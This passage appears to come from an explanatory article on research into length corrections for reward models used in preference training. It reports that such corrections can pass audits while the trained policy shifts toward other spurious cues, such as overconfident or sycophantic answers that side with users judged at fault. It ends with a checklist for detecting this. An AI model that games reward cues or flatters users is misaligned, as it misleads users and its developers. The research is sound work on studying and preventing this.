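Sycophancy didn't change significantly, although a penalty on length could have increased it. Lamparth and colleagues examined 14,375 responses by eight models to Reddit posters whom other users had judged to be at fault. Responses that sided with the poster were about 125 characters shorter than the rest, after controlling for model and prompt. A correlation between two features makes substitution possible but doesn't guarantee it.

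### Corrections that pass the audit

The same researchers re-tested two published length corrections, one of which some of them had helped develop. They applied both to five reward models, which then picked the best of several answers. One correction reduced the average strength of the correlation between score and length on AlpacaEval from 0.316 to 0.037. But when they compared answers to the same prompt, four of the five reward models now favored shorter answers, and in three of them the correlation was stronger than before the correction.

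Suppose one prompt has a 100-word answer that scores 5 and a 200-word answer that scores 4, and another has a 300-word answer that scores 5.5 and a 400-word answer that scores 4.5. Length and score are uncorrelated across the four answers, but the shorter answer to each prompt scores one point higher, so a policy that picks the higher-scoring answer will always pick the shorter one. Optimisation compares answers to the same prompt, so differences between prompts don't affect it. A developer should therefore subtract each prompt's average from the scores and features before measuring how much the reward model relies on those features.

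The effects on quality were mixed. The length-controlled win rate fell below its original level in two cases and rose in two others. Accuracy on the GSM8K maths problems fell by 3.6 points in one case.

### Why audit scores can't tell the outcomes apart

All six outcomes in the table could occur with the same reward model, correction and audit answers. Only the reference policy differs, and the audit answers may contain no information about it. In their proof, Lamparth and colleagues construct four reference policies for which the same correction produces, respectively, success, success with another bias increased, substitution and overcorrection. Any score calculated from the audit answers is identical in all four cases, even if the auditor knows the true quality of every answer.

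The result applies to accuracy on RewardBench, RewardBench 2 and RM-Bench, and to any combination of such scores. More audit answers or better labels wouldn't help.

Accuracy on pairs also doesn't measure the scale of the rewards. Doubling every reward doesn't change the rankings, but it has the same effect as halving β, which moves the policy further from the reference. A correction usually changes the spread of the scores, and so changes how far the policy moves. In the Gaussian example, removing the length weight lowers the variance of the reward from 0.30 to 0.25. If the covariance were −0.6, removing the weight would raise the variance from 0.20 to 0.25.

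To get the missing evidence, the developer optimises one policy against the original reward and another against the corrected one, then compares their answers. The change in true quality shows whether the correction worked, and changes in the other spurious features show whether the bias has moved to one of them. Lamparth and colleagues prove that these measurements are enough to classify every outcome, provided the list of spurious features is complete.

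They then surveyed 30 published works on reducing bias in preference learning. None reported all of this evidence.

| What the evidence covers | Works |
|---|---|
| True quality fell in at least one setting | 5 |
| The trained policy improved, but the work didn't report the changes in other spurious features needed to rule out substitution | 12 |
| No measurement of the change in the trained policy's true quality | 13 |

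For two of the five works in the first row, the fall appeared only when Lamparth and colleagues re-tested the method. None of the 30 works measured how confident the trained policy's answers were, although penalizing length discourages hedging.

### How much the argument establishes

The proof shows that audit scores can be the same for very different outcomes, but not how often that happens with real reward models. The survey doesn't show that either, because a method that lacks the evidence may still work well. One of the methods that Lamparth and colleagues re-tested improved true quality for four of the five reward models.

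The proof also requires the audit answers to come from a source other than the reference policy. A developer who audits the reference policy's answers can, in principle, predict the result of training by weighting each answer by exp(R̃/β) relative to the other answers to the same prompt. This works only for mild optimisation. The GRPO experiment used a β of 0.02, which gives an answer e⁵⁰ times the weight of one that scores a point lower. The prediction for each prompt would then depend on a single answer, so the developer would still have to train a policy and examine what it writes.

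To classify an outcome, the developer has to measure true quality, which the reward model was supposed to approximate, and decide which features are spurious. The theory doesn't settle how to do either. Under the observational definition, length usually counts as relevant, so an increase in length wouldn't count as substitution. Lamparth and colleagues reply that anyone who sets out to remove a feature has already declared it spurious. The comparison also uses only averages, so average confidence could stay the same even if half of the answers became more confident and half less.

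Their only full training experiment used one small policy model, one reward model and one set of prompts. It shows that a length penalty can have this effect, but the size of the effect could be quite different in a larger model.

Developers of the newer training methods can also reply that their methods address more than one cue. DynaCF edits several surface features, and the decoder penalises anything unrelated to the prompt, which may make it less likely that one cue will simply replace another. But a confident, false answer can fit its prompt perfectly and so escape the decoder's penalty, and DynaCF can detect only the features that its rules change. Finding out whether the wider coverage is enough requires training a policy.

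A remedy that fails this test can still be useful for other purposes. If a company uses a reward model only to compare finished answers, nothing is optimised against it, and better accuracy on representative pairs is a good reason to adopt the remedy. Even in training, a large gain in accuracy may justify a small rise in confidence, as long as the developer knows about the rise.

### Checks before using a corrected reward

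1. List the features to track before training. Lamparth and colleagues recommend at least length, confidence and sycophancy. Add any feature that the correction might affect, and decide how large a change would be unacceptable.
2. Measure invariance and sensitivity on edited answers for both the original and the corrected reward model. A correction that makes the model miss real faults isn't worth taking further.
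3. Measure reliance among answers to the same prompt, and record the spread of the scores before and after the correction.
4. Have each reward model pick the best of several answers from the same reference policy. This requires no training and can expose large side effects cheaply.
5. Run short training runs against both rewards, with several random seeds. Repeat them with at least one reference policy from a different model family.
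6. Adjust the corrected reward to the same spread as the original and repeat the comparison. If the side effect disappears, the correction had mainly changed the strength of optimisation.
7. Measure true quality without using either reward model, for example with open-ended questions that have known answers. Multiple-choice questions alone would have missed the damage in the GRPO experiment. With 1,000 questions and accuracy near 50%, the 95% interval for the difference between two policies extends about 4 points either way, or less if both answer the same questions.
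8. If quality falls, try a quarter, half and three quarters of the correction. An improvement at a lower strength suggests that the full correction was too strong. If quality falls at every strength, the feature was probably carrying something useful.
9. Read a sample of the new policy's answers beside the old one's, without knowing which is which, and look for habits that aren't on the list. Add any that turn up and measure them too.
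10. Repeat the comparison when the policy model changes, because the same correction can have a different effect on a different reference policy.
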